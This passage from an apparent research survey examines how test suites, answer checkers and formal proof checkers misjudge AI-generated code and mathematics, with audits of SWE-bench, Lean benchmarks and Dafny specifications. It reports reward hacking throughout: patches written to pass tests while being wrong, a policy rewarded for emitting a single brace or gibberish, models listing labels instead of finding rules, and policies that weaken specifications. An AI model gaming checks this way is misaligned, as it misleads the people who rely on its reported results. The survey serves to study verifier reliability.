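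*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) presented EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra tests by using a language model and by mutating existing inputs. It raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764.1, according to the *EvalPlus Poster*. Across 26 models, the largest drop in the share of problems solved was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. A reduced suite with an average of 16.1 tests was about as effective as the full one, which again suggests that the choice of tests matters more than their number. The team also had to correct some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

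### Wrong patches that pass

Most recent audits concern SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue and the project's code and writes a *patch*, a set of code changes. SWE-bench accepts the patch if it passes the evaluation tests, which fail without a fix, and the regression tests, which already passed. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks kept after three annotators reviewed each one. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that developers wrote most of the evaluation tests to confirm one particular fix. There is little reason to expect such tests to separate right patches from wrong ones in general.

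Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many tasks have a test suite that accepts a wrong patch. For each task, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to make the program behave incorrectly but still pass the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it had three rounds and could use the logs of earlier failures in the second and third. Rajan ran every patch against the project's own tests in an isolated copy of the project's software environment, and counted a task as hackable if at least one patch passed.

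Of 50 tasks, Rajan dropped one because even its known correct patch failed. The test suites for 14 of the remaining 49 (29%) accepted a wrong patch, 9 of them in the first round. Rajan also tried one wrong patch on each of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of environments for training coding models. One task failed for technical reasons and three patches could not be applied. The test suites for 4 of the remaining 16 tasks (25%) accepted the wrong patch.

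These samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym, and the SWE-bench tasks come from only two of the 12 projects. Rajan treats the figures as lower bounds because a stronger model or a longer search would presumably break more suites. But the figures could also be too high. Running the patches confirmed that they passed, but a task can count as hackable without any run showing that its patch is wrong. Rajan instead assumes that the model followed its instructions.

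A suite that a deliberate attacker can fool may still work well on honest attempts. Rajan therefore took 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and compared each one's pass rate on the 14 flagged tasks with its pass rate on the other 35. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, the pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on the flagged ones (95% interval 11.8 to 16.5). The difference was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

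That interval seems much too narrow as evidence about test suites in general. All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so adding submissions doesn't reduce the effect of chance differences in which tasks fell into which group. If average pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the choice of tasks alone gives the difference between a group of 14 tasks and a group of 35 a standard error of 9.5 points, and the interval widens to roughly −5 to 33. The flagged tasks may also be easier in ways the human ratings missed. The result is consistent with models benefiting from weak tests, but it doesn't establish that they do.

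Retesting the submitted patches gives more direct evidence. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the 30 highest-ranked submissions to SWE-bench Verified. They used a language model to write stronger tests, partly by inventing plausible wrong patches and then writing tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (20%). In one task, a database password had to be converted to text before use. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Two of the team classified 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

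Estimates of this kind depend heavily on how the search is done. An earlier tool, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, took patches by the model Claude Opus 4.8 and searched for inputs on which they behaved differently from the reference patch. The model's score fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. (The paper describes this drop of 26.8 points as a share of the passing patches, but as a share of those it is 32%.)

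A patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be correct, because the issue may not specify the behaviour. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called PatchDiff, in which people inspected 77 patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference on some input. The inspectors judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

### When added tests reject right code

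The natural way to fix a weak test suite is to add tests. For a fixed set of patches, an extra test can make the suite reject more of them, but never accept more. Adding tests can therefore reduce false positives, but it can also increase false negatives and can never reduce them.

Both errors have occurred on one SWE-bench task, which concerns `escape()`, a function in the web framework Django that replaces special characters with codes that are safe to display in a web page. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch that changes this function as the issue requires but omits a necessary change in the code that turns web addresses into links. The developers' tests check only the output of `escape()`, so the incomplete patch passes. Rajan had a model write additional tests for the same task. One of them requires `escape()` to turn the codes back into characters, which is the opposite of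 what it does, so the correct patch fails that test.

Rajan tried to repair 11 tasks with poor quality scores by having a model write tests that would reject the wrong patches. At first, a second model read the new tests and judged whether they would work, and it approved the repairs for 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan then ran the tests behind 8 of its 24 individual approvals. One behaved as intended, six failed on the known correct solution, and the test runner could not load the eighth. The second model's reasoning about what the tests would check was sensible, but it did not detect that they failed to run properly.

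Rajan then changed the procedure so that every new test first ran against the known correct solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) rejected that solution, so adding any one of them to its suite would have made the whole suite reject it. Discarding the bad tests without replacing them would have left only 3 of the 11 tasks repaired, but letting the model try again raised that to 9. For these retries, a simple request for more tests worked as well as a prompt designed to produce varied ones.

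This filter is easy to apply and clearly worth having, but it checks each test against only one correct solution, so a test can pass the filter and still reject other correct solutions. In the repaired version of the procedure, a model still judged whether each surviving test would catch the wrong patch, instead of running the test.

Yu and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Their procedure included a step to loosen tests that were too closely tied to the reference patch. When they inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they still found 53 with such tests, which they revised or removed. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks affected. The share of correct patches that the tests rejected could be higher or lower. Leaving out these 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, which is 15% of the total.

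Automatically generated inputs can also be invalid. A contest problem usually sets limits on its inputs, such as at most 50 boxes in a row, and a correct program may crash on 60. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues have a model write a program that checks each generated input against the problem's limits before it becomes a test. They needed many new tests because about 4,000 problems in their training dataset had five or fewer.

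### Requirements that the task never states

False negatives are common even in suites that nobody has strengthened. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to create: faulty tests and contamination.

The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 82 of these tasks, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and about 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and the audit did not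 cover the other 362. Because the audit started from failures, it was also poorly suited to finding wrong patches that pass the tests.

OpenAI divided most of the faults into two types:

- *Narrow tests*, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, require a particular implementation. In one task for the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test has run.
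- *Wide tests*, in 18.8%, check for behaviour that the description leaves out. One change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three.

Contamination means that a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI had one model question three others and found that each could reproduce the reference patch or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Contamination and tests that require unstated details make each other worse, because passing such tests can then depend on memory as much as programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

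A related fault occurs when a problem has several valid outputs and the grader accepts only one. Suppose the task is to return any two numbers from the list 1, 9, 4, 6 that add up to 10. If the test lists only 1 and 9 as correct, it will reject 4 and 6. A grader that checks that the two numbers come from the list and add up to 10 would accept both pairs, but someone has to write such a grader for each problem. The AlphaCode team's rule that 30 correct solutions must agree avoids the fault in new tests by discarding most inputs with several valid outputs, but this leaves those inputs untested.

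Aggarwal and Hu estimated how common such overspecified tests are. They used two language models to judge, from each task's description and tests, whether every reasonable correct patch would pass. On tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of those that human reviewers had found overspecified and 4% of those that seemed fine. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One flagged task is to stop a date-selection tool from crashing when someone enters a very large year, but the test passes only if the tool returns exactly the text "0-0-0". Returning the submitted values, as the tool already does for other invalid dates, would also stop the crash. The 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the rest.

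To check the flags by running code, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then retried 2,186 patches that had failed only the evaluation tests. Of these, 1,331 (61%) passed. This is an upper limit on how many right patches the original tests had rejected, because loosened tests may also accept wrong patches. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these passing patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

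OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with larger tasks, as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers found 249. Some had overly strict tests or missing requirements. Others had tests too weak to catch an incomplete patch, which was the fault human reviewers chose most often, for 9.4% of the benchmark. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, that pass rate must include broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

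### Using a stock suite as gold

Judging a gold score requires false-positive and false-negative rates, but most of these figures are shares of tasks or of accepted patches. Two of the audits of SWE-bench Verified allow a rough estimate of those rates. The original tests accepted 11,041 of 15,000 attempts (30 submissions on 500 tasks each) and rejected 3,959. Suppose that all 2,184 accepted patches that Yu and colleagues later rejected were wrong, and that the other accepted patches were right.

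If every patch that the original tests rejected was wrong, the suite accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, a false-positive rate of 36%. If instead the 1,331 patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests were right, the false-positive rate is 45% and the false-negative rate is 13%. The second estimate assumes that both papers used the same 30 submissions, which they may not have. Youden's J, the factor by which constant error rates shrink a measured change in correctness, is between about 0.4 and 0.6. A real fall of 5 percentage points in correctness would therefore appear as a fall of 2 to 3 points, even if training left the error rates unchanged.

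A suite's errors are also fixed for each task. It accepts the same wrong program every time, so drawing more outputs per task does not average the errors away. Overspecified tests can also create the appearance of overoptimisation. If 16% of tasks were practically impossible to pass, the gold score of a policy that solved every other task would level off at 84%. Its score on a training verifier with looser tests would keep rising, and the growing gap would resemble the one seen when scores from learned gold models plateau under reinforcement learning. An experimenter would need to inspect the failures, as OpenAI did, to distinguish overspecified tests from real overoptimisation.

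Contamination can hide a real loss in the same way, because a policy that remembers the reference patch has in effect had access to the gold standard. Longer suites reduce some of these problems. Experimenters have already trained on MBPP's tests and scored the results with the longer MBPP+ suite, although MBPP+ has wrong tests and reference solutions of its own. No suite tests whether a project's maintainers would want to merge the code.

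Whether a stock test suite is accurate enough for an experiment therefore depends on the size of the expected effect. If the proxy rises by 40 points and the suite's pass rate falls by 20, errors of the size found in these audits are unlikely to explain the whole divergence unless they changed a great deal during training. But a few dozen faulty tasks could easily produce a difference of two or three points between training methods.

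## How far can a program settle correctness in mathematics?

A test suite runs code on a sample of inputs, so it can miss an input on which the code fails. Correctness seems easier to check in mathematics. Many problems have a single final answer, which an *answer checker* can compare with a key, and this comparison supplies the reward in most RLVR on mathematics. Where a problem asks for a proof, a *proof checker* can check every step if someone has written the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Either program could serve as a reference verifier, but answer checkers often reject right answers, and proof checkers can accept a proof of a formal statement that differs from the intended theorem.

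### From a written answer to a verdict

A rule-based answer checker works in three steps:

1. *Extraction* finds the final answer in the response, usually inside a box that the prompt told the model to use.
2. *Normalisation* rewrites the answer in a standard form, for example by removing spaces, units and commands from LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models write mathematics.
3. *Comparison* decides whether the result equals the key. Simple checkers compare the two texts. More elaborate ones turn both into algebraic expressions and test whether the difference simplifies to zero.

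*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer that a checker rejected. The problem states that α and β are acute angles with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and asks for β. The answer key gives π/4, and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle. Extracting the answer is easy here, but a checker that removes the degree sign then compares 45 with π/4, which is about 0.785. A rule that treated 45 and π/4 as equal would fix this case but cause false positives on questions that are not about angles. To avoid both errors, the checker would have to take the question into account, which rule-based checkers generally don't do.

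### Many right answers rejected, few wrong ones accepted

Huang and colleagues measured the errors of three widely used checkers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected two responses to each problem, 8,000 in total. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each response by comparing its final answer with the answer key. Two people labelled a sample of 1,000 responses in the same way, and GPT-4o agreed with them closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

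The team reports two figures for each checker. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, so the false-negative rate is 100% minus recall. On responses from their strongest model, precision was almost always above 99% and never below 98.8%. Recall was lower and varied a good deal. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on general science questions.

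| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's headline average recall is 86%, but only the Verl checker matches that figure. The other two checkers average 92% and 93% on the mathematics datasets. Much of the difference is probably because Verl's checker mostly compares text, while the others interpret LaTeX.

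Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Math-Verify accepted about 92% of the right answers from two models that reason at length, and more from two weaker models. Huang and colleagues say this is because only the stronger models solve the harder problems, whose answers are harder to match. A fall in recall from 95% to 92% would hide a rise from 60% to 62% in a policy's share of right answers.

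The high precision is reassuring, but the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, also depends on recall and on how many of the policy's answers are right. A checker with 99% precision and 86% recall accepts about 2% of wrong answers if 70% of the policy's answers are right, and about 17% if 95% are right. Other evidence suggests that false positives are rare. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

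They also report that checker failures cluster by problem, with a correlation of 0.53 among eight responses to the same problem. At that correlation, eight responses provide about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger error figure in *TinyV*. They collected 226,000 responses that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected and asked two language models to judge them again. Both models considered 87,000 of these responses (38.5%) right, and a manual check of 200 found only one mistake. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or in the answer key. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. If a checker rejects 200 of 1,000 responses and 77 of those are right, the false-negative rate is about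 9%, assuming that all the accepted answers are right.

During training against the same checker, about 20% of the responses were right answers that it had rejected. Xu and colleagues had selected problems on which it accepted only one response in four from an earlier model, which probably favoured problems whose answers are hard to match. They also found that by the end of training, about half of the problems had produced at least one false negative, and they suggest that the policy was writing answers in new ways. That may be true, but a cumulative count like this can only rise, so it is little help in judging whether the checker's error rate changed.

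### The same answer under different checkers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) compared four checkers on rewritten answers whose correctness was known in advance. The audit started from 4,990 reference answers and produced 307,420 verdicts. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% on rewrites that kept the meaning and that each checker claimed to handle.

Two configurations of one library, Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of these rewrites. One reads only plain expressions and isn't meant to handle some of the forms, so the figure partly reflects a difference in purpose. But many failures had nothing to do with mathematics. For the configuration that reads LaTeX, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms it was supposed to handle. For example, it accepted the fraction ½ written in LaTeX but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Real models do not produce all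 of Xin's rewrites equally often, so these percentages are not error rates for any particular policy.

If training led a policy to end its answers with a full stop, a reference verifier that rejects final full stops would record a collapse in accuracy, even though the mathematics was as good as before.

Xin also found a systematic false positive. One checker accepts any number that differs from the key by at most 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were wrong by one. The checker accepted all 206 whose key was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest.

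The overall false-positive rate for these answers is 16%, which does not reflect the rate in either group. Being off by one is a common mistake in counting problems, so a policy could benefit from this fault without learning to exploit it. A trial on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular source of test problems, would not reveal the fault because all its answers are below 1,000. An audit that used only right answers would even make this checker look good, because it accepted every right answer for which it returned a verdict. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, usually because it could not parse them.

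### A model brought in to correct the program

Because rule-based checkers reject so many right answers, some developers add a language model as a second judge. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a hybrid verifier that applied Math-Verify first, then used a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to recheck every answer Math-Verify had not accepted. This policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for a policy trained with Math-Verify alone.

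The team then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers. On the responses that Math-Verify had not accepted, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, but it was a worse verifier for training. The best policy trained with it averaged 55.6%, and the reward rose suddenly after about 450 training steps.

To check whether the rise was real, Huang and colleagues sampled responses to 1,000 training problems from each saved version of the policy and had GPT-4o judge them. They call GPT-4o's judgments the "oracle" reward. With Math-Verify alone, or with the small model before fine-tuning, the training reward and the oracle reward stayed close. With the fine-tuned model, they separated after about 450 steps, and the oracle reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single opening brace or a long stretch of meaningless text.

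This is the kind of overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, and the gold standard was again a model. The experiment used GPT-4o because the available programs misjudged too many correct answers. GPT-4o had also supplied the labels for fine-tuning the small judge that served as the proxy, so the proxy was an imperfect copy of the gold standard, as it was in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The proxy could therefore have learned a systematic error from GPT-4o, and an error they shared would not have produced a gap between their scores.

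However, Math-Verify could have detected this particular failure. The hybrid used the small judge only for answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, so Math-Verify had already rejected every brace and piece of gibberish that earned a reward. A sharp rise in the share of reward coming from the small judge would have been a clear warning. Math-Verify is unreliable on correct answers in unusual forms, but that limitation didn't apply here because the hacked outputs were not correct answers.

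Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, a model-based judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. This judge did not fail, and the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout.

### Errors in the key

Comparing an answer with the key perfectly doesn't help if the key is wrong. Physics benchmarks use the same kind of answer checking, and two recent audits of them found many faulty keys. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations with known answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. It first appeared to have failed several more, but the specialists rechecked those problems and found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were all right once these were corrected.

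A gold score based on the original key would have counted those answers as failures. This problem gets worse as policies improve, because a policy that is more accurate than the key loses points wherever the key is wrong. The corrections that Chandra and colleagues describe also began with a disagreement between the key and the model, so, like discrepant resolution, they miss any error that both made.

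Chandra and colleagues also tried to avoid comparing formulas. Where the natural answer was a formula, they specified values for the quantities in it and asked for a number. This makes comparison much easier but slightly raises the risk of false positives, since two different formulas can agree at one point. For example, x² and 2x are both 4 when x = 2. After the final runs, they discovered that two of the questions had left a convention unspecified. They adjusted the marking to accept the conventions the models had used, and they warn that other ambiguities may remain.

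Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. One benchmark scores a formula by how many edits would turn it into the formula in the answer key. It gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, even though the two are equal. On three of the benchmarks, the physicists examined 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6-Sol. They blamed the checker, the question or the key for 148 and the model for four.

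The corrected scores were far higher, but they probably overstate the improvement. On the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, with only 116 of the original 202 questions remaining. Ansari and colleagues had looked for faults there only in questions that the model failed on every attempt, and removing faulty questions only from the failures raises the score. Their audit also could not find wrong answers that a checker had accepted.

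Errors in the answer key are a particular problem when the training verifier and the reference verifier share that key. If the key is wrong on a problem, both programs reject the right answer and accept the wrong one, even if they compare answers differently. The policy then earns reward for learning the wrong answer, and the gold score rises too. GPT-4o's labels in the study by Huang and colleagues would not have caught these errors, because GPT-4o judged answers against the key.

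### Right answers from invalid reasoning

An answer checker checks only the final answer of a solution. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets 1/4. The method is invalid, but the checker would accept the solution because the answer is right. Whether accepting it is an error depends on what the task was meant to measure. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the intended standard includes valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

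They describe one benchmark where this happened. Each task asked for a general rule that explained a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the output gave the right labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list each example's label instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

The same blind spot affected an early experiment that used a program as the gold standard, published a year before the paper by Gao and colleagues. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school-level problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled a solution correct if its final number matched the key. They then trained a second model to predict these labels. On the test problems, they used best-of-n with the second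 model as the proxy and compared the chosen solution's final number with the key.

Accuracy rose until the number of samples, n, reached about 400, then began to fall. By the usual formula, 400 samples correspond to a KL divergence of about 5 nats. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search finds more incorrect solutions that the learned model scores highly. The final answer was a good enough gold standard to show the fall in accuracy, and when answers are whole numbers, the comparison itself leaves little room for error.

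But Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. Both the labels and the gold score counted these as correct. If selection increasingly favoured such solutions, the reasoning could have started to get worse before accuracy fell, and the experiment would not have shown it.

The size of this problem depends on how easily a policy can reach the right answer by accident. A blind guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, and one time in a thousand when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Models that grade each reasoning step could help, but they bring back the weaknesses of learned rewards. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that was trained against such a model and lost 43% of its reward gain when someone reworded its responses. A proof checker also examines every step, but style does not affect its verdict.

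### What a proof checker establishes

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and their proofs. A proof usually consists of *tactics*, which are commands that fill in steps automatically. Lean converts them into a complete formal proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows the rules of Lean's logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Errors elsewhere, such as a faulty tactic, normally do no harm because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

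This guarantee still depends on some software and some assumptions. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe how each of them can fail:

- *The kernel.* A bug here could let a false proof through, which is why its developers keep it small.
- *The axioms.* Lean lets anyone declare a statement as an axiom. If a file contains the target theorem as an axiom, a model can "prove" it by citing it. Authors of benchmarks often leave the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should go, and this also makes the statement available for citation.
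- *The build.* This is the rest of the software, up to the program that reports success. A command called `native_decide` relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel, and bugs in the compiler have led to proofs of false statements.

One such fault has already produced false results. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let the tactic `apply?` report success even though no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a patched version of Lean, listing the axioms behind each proof, and running `comparator`, a tool that accepts only a conservative set of axioms and forbids `native_decide`. They note that `comparator` would not by itself have dealt with the `apply?` bug.

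With these precautions, a proof checker should have a false-positive rate very close to zero on the task of proving the formal statement. False negatives are more likely, because a mathematician might accept a proof that omits a routine step, while Lean will reject the whole proof until someone fills it in. A policy's pass rate in Lean therefore measures how often it can write complete formal proofs, which is harder than knowing how to solve the problem.

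### A true theorem that says something else

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, not the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem concerned a sequence whose smallest period is N, where a period is a number of places you can shift the sequence without changing it. An earlier formal version expressed "smallest" by assuming that no natural number below N is a period.

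In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. Shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing, so 0 is a period of every sequence. For any positive N, the assumption therefore contradicts itself, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. A model could prove the theorem in a line or two by pointing out the contradiction, without doing any combinatorics, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. Requiring that no *positive* number below N be a period fixes the statement.

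Mistakes can also make a theorem impossible to prove. A problem in another collection, ProverBench, concerns the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, this equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions satisfy u + x√3 = ±(2 + √3)ⁿ for some integer n. The original problem swapped u and x. The Lean version kept this error, left out the definition u = y − 2x, and required the formula to hold for every natural number n instead of for some n.

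The Lean version of the theorem is false. It permits u = 0 and n = 0, and x = 0 and y = 1 solve the equation, so the theorem would imply that 0 = 1. No policy can pass this item, so a reference verifier that included it would record a failure every time.

Other errors come from Lean's conventions. Division by zero gives zero, and subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. This makes the statement n − 1 + 1 = n false for n = 0. A careless translation can therefore change the meaning of a problem without producing an error message.

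Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a collection of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The proof was valid, and Aristotle had followed its instructions. Scoring it as a solution to Erdős's problem would have been a false positive, even though every program involved worked correctly.

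Translating a problem and its answer into formal language before checking them can introduce the same kind of error. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that turns a problem and its proposed answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Its precision was 84.5%, well below the 99% of simple rule-based checkers.

### A specification that a trivial program meets

Formal verification of programs leaves the same gap. In Dafny, a programmer writes the code together with a specification, and an automatic prover tries to show that the code meets the specification on every possible input. The result is only as good as the specification. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, discuss a function that should return the larger of two numbers, with the single requirement that the result be at least a. This program meets it:

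```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (max: int)
  ensures max >= a
{
  max := a;
}
```

Suppose a program should return the larger of a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be at least a. Dafny will certify a program that always returns a, even though it returns 2 for the inputs 2 and 5. Adding the requirement that the result be at least b is still not enough, because a program that returns |a| + |b| satisfies both conditions. The specification must also say that the result is one of the two inputs.

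*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a search function that takes a list and a value x, and returns a position i. The specification has three parts: i lies between 0 and the length of the list, the element at position i is x if i is less than the length, and no earlier element is x. Without the last part, a program can satisfy the specification by always returning the length of the list, which signals that x is missing, without searching the list. A policy that is allowed to edit the specification can therefore earn reward easily by deleting that part.

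Dafny also rejects some correct programs. Its prover usually needs hints, such as a statement of what remains true each time a loop repeats. If the policy writes correct code but inadequate hints, verification fails. A training run that improves the hints will raise the pass rate without improving the code.

### Audits of specifications and their results

If the formal statement is the weak point, an experimenter needs a way to check it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for common faults and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,300 statements in total. The programs produced 4,833 warnings and certified the fault in 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other. Half of the 398 were axioms in ProverBench. Many statements appear in several versions, and most warnings are unconfirmed,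 so neither 4,833 nor 398 can be used to give an error rate for the benchmarks.

Programs of this sort cannot detect that a translator has left out a condition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore used language models to compare the original problems with their formal versions. On a set of 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It could narrow down what people had to read but not replace them. More recent models may do better.

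Faulty statements changed the scores in both directions. After the team corrected 20 statements with certified faults, one prover solved three of them and another solved two, though neither had solved any of the original versions. In the ProofNet benchmark, correcting statements that had been too weak lowered the pass rates. An average score can look reasonable when the two kinds of error partly cancel out, but the balance may shift as training changes which statements the policy can prove.

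Experts make these mistakes too. Zeng and colleagues report that an earlier analysis found that 10% of the expert-written specifications in the DafnySynthesis collection were wrong. In their own review, they found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

They detect weak specifications automatically by using Dafny to test whether a specification determines the program's output. In the example above, Dafny takes an arbitrary number that is at least a and tries to prove that it equals the larger of a and b. The proof fails, which exposes the weakness. When both this proof and the ordinary verification succeed, the program and the specification describe the same behaviour.

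This test is useful, but it can pass a program that does the wrong thing. If the user wants the larger of two numbers and the model writes both a program and a specification for the smaller, the two match but the user still gets the wrong function. Zeng and colleagues therefore translate the specification back into ordinary language so that the user, or in their experiments another model, can compare it with the request. The test also seems too strict for tasks with several valid outputs. For example, if a search function may return any position where x occurs, and x occurs twice, a correct specification does not determine the output.

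Ma and colleagues avoid the problem of weak specifications during training by fixing the specification in advance. When computing the reward, they compare every submission's specification with the original, penalise any change, and check for commands that make the prover accept a claim without proof. A submission that passes verification by changing the specification or using such commands scores less than a partial attempt that does neither.

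Under this reward, the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks for which the policy produced verified code rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. On SWE-Proof, which pairs real software issues with formal specifications, it rose from 56.3% to 100%. Training and evaluation both used formal verification against a given specification, so these figures cannot show whether the specification is itself wrong. Ma and colleagues also used a more independent measure, in which the policy had to write a patch for the actual software as well. The share of issues whose patch passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. A policy can therefore succeed on every formal task and still fail many of the practical ones. These failures do not mean that the verified programs were wrong, since the verified program is a separate model of the required behaviour and the tests have faults of their own.

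The work of checking specifications depends on their number and length. When AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, OpenAI published a formal proof. To check whether it proved the right thing, mathematicians had to read one theorem and its definitions. An overoptimisation experiment needs specifications for hundreds of tasks, and the median specification in SWE-Proof is 117 lines long.

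## What is learned from tasks where a program defines the truth?

A specification is easiest to check when it fits on one line, such as "add these numbers" or "reach 57 using 6, 83, 96 and 10 once each". In closed tasks like these, an exact program can score every output while a deliberately faulty copy of it provides the reward. This setup is the closest counterpart to the experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, except that the experimenter usually chooses the proxy's errors instead of letting them arise from imperfect learning.

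The proof by Moya and colleagues shows why the exact program matters so much. A training verifier's verdicts do not depend on which of the accepted outputs are correct. If the correctness of some of those outputs changed but the verifier did not, training would produce the same outputs, rewards and weight updates with the same probabilities. A monitor that has access only to these records therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

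The condition for overoptimisation is also simple. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct output. Let p be the share of outputs it accepts, and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of correct outputs is then p(1 − q), but without an exact check the experimenter can measure only p.

### Sums with planted errors

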